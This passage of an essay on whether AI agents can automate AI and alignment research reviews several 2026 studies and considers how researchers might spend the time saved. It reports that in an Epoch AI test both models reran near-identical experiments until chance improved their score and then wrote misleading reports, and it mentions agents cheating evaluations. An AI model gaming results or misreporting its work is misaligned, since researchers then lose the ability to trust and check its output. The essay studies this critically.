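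*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that did require invention. Two models each had 3,000 hours of processor time to devise a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, then wrote misleading reports. Newer models that probably knew the paper still fell short of its results, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

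*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that had no score. The questions came from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt, and those papers' authors reviewed the agents' work. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars to spend. They did all the engineering, but the reviewers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers.

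The agents began with their most ambitious ideas but dropped them within ten hours, after small, inadequate tests. When automated reviewers criticized the research design, they added caveats instead of rethinking it. They finished with more than half their main budget unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written them. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with another model, it made nearly all the same mistakes.

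Wentworth's Carol does much the same, though an AI agent has no career to protect. Researchers may therefore give up on hard questions too early even without pressure from funders. But developers often train these models on tasks with a quick, clear measure of success, and that training could affect the models much as a series of short grants affects a person.

### How researchers might use the time they save

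Wen and colleagues make the hopeful case for automation. Well-specified problems now take researchers' time away from vaguer, riskier ones that need human judgment. Their agents cost about $22 an hour. If anyone can solve a tractable problem that cheaply, solving one will do less for a newcomer's career, and funders may give more credit for finding a good question. The organizers of FOCS are already considering such a change for theoretical computer science.

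However, people have to check what the agents produce, as Epoch AI's researchers found when both models misled them. Suppose ten researchers each spend 30 hours a week on measurable problems, and agents take over all of this work, saving 300 hours. If the agents produce 20 results a week and each takes six hours to check, 180 hours remain for other questions. If they produce 50, checking takes up all the time saved, and a laboratory that gets credit for each result has good reason to ask for that many.

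Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in alignment research to shift to designing evaluations that agents can't cheat. This work takes skill and may raise new questions, but it also draws people towards problems they can score. As agents produce more measurable results, conceptual papers will make up a smaller share of the field's output, and readers may overlook them.

Automation's effect on which problems the field chooses will probably depend on why newcomers now choose tractable ones. If the cause is selection, people who publish many automated results may outlast colleagues who use the time they save to think, and automation will make the field more cautious unless funders change how they review people. If good tractable problems are running out, agents may finish them sooner and leave people with mostly conceptual work. Automation could help or harm training. Newcomers who no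 longer do small projects may avoid the habit of looking only for puzzles, but they may also miss the practice that teaches them to recognize a bad result.

In the short run, a large increase in checkable work seems more likely, because agents already do such work well and most funders still reward it. Alignment teams at AI companies should show the effects early, since they can run the most agents. Their members could record how they divide their time between conceptual questions, designing benchmarks and checking agents' results. If the same people spend more hours on conceptual questions in 2027 than in 2026, that would be good evidence for the hopeful case.
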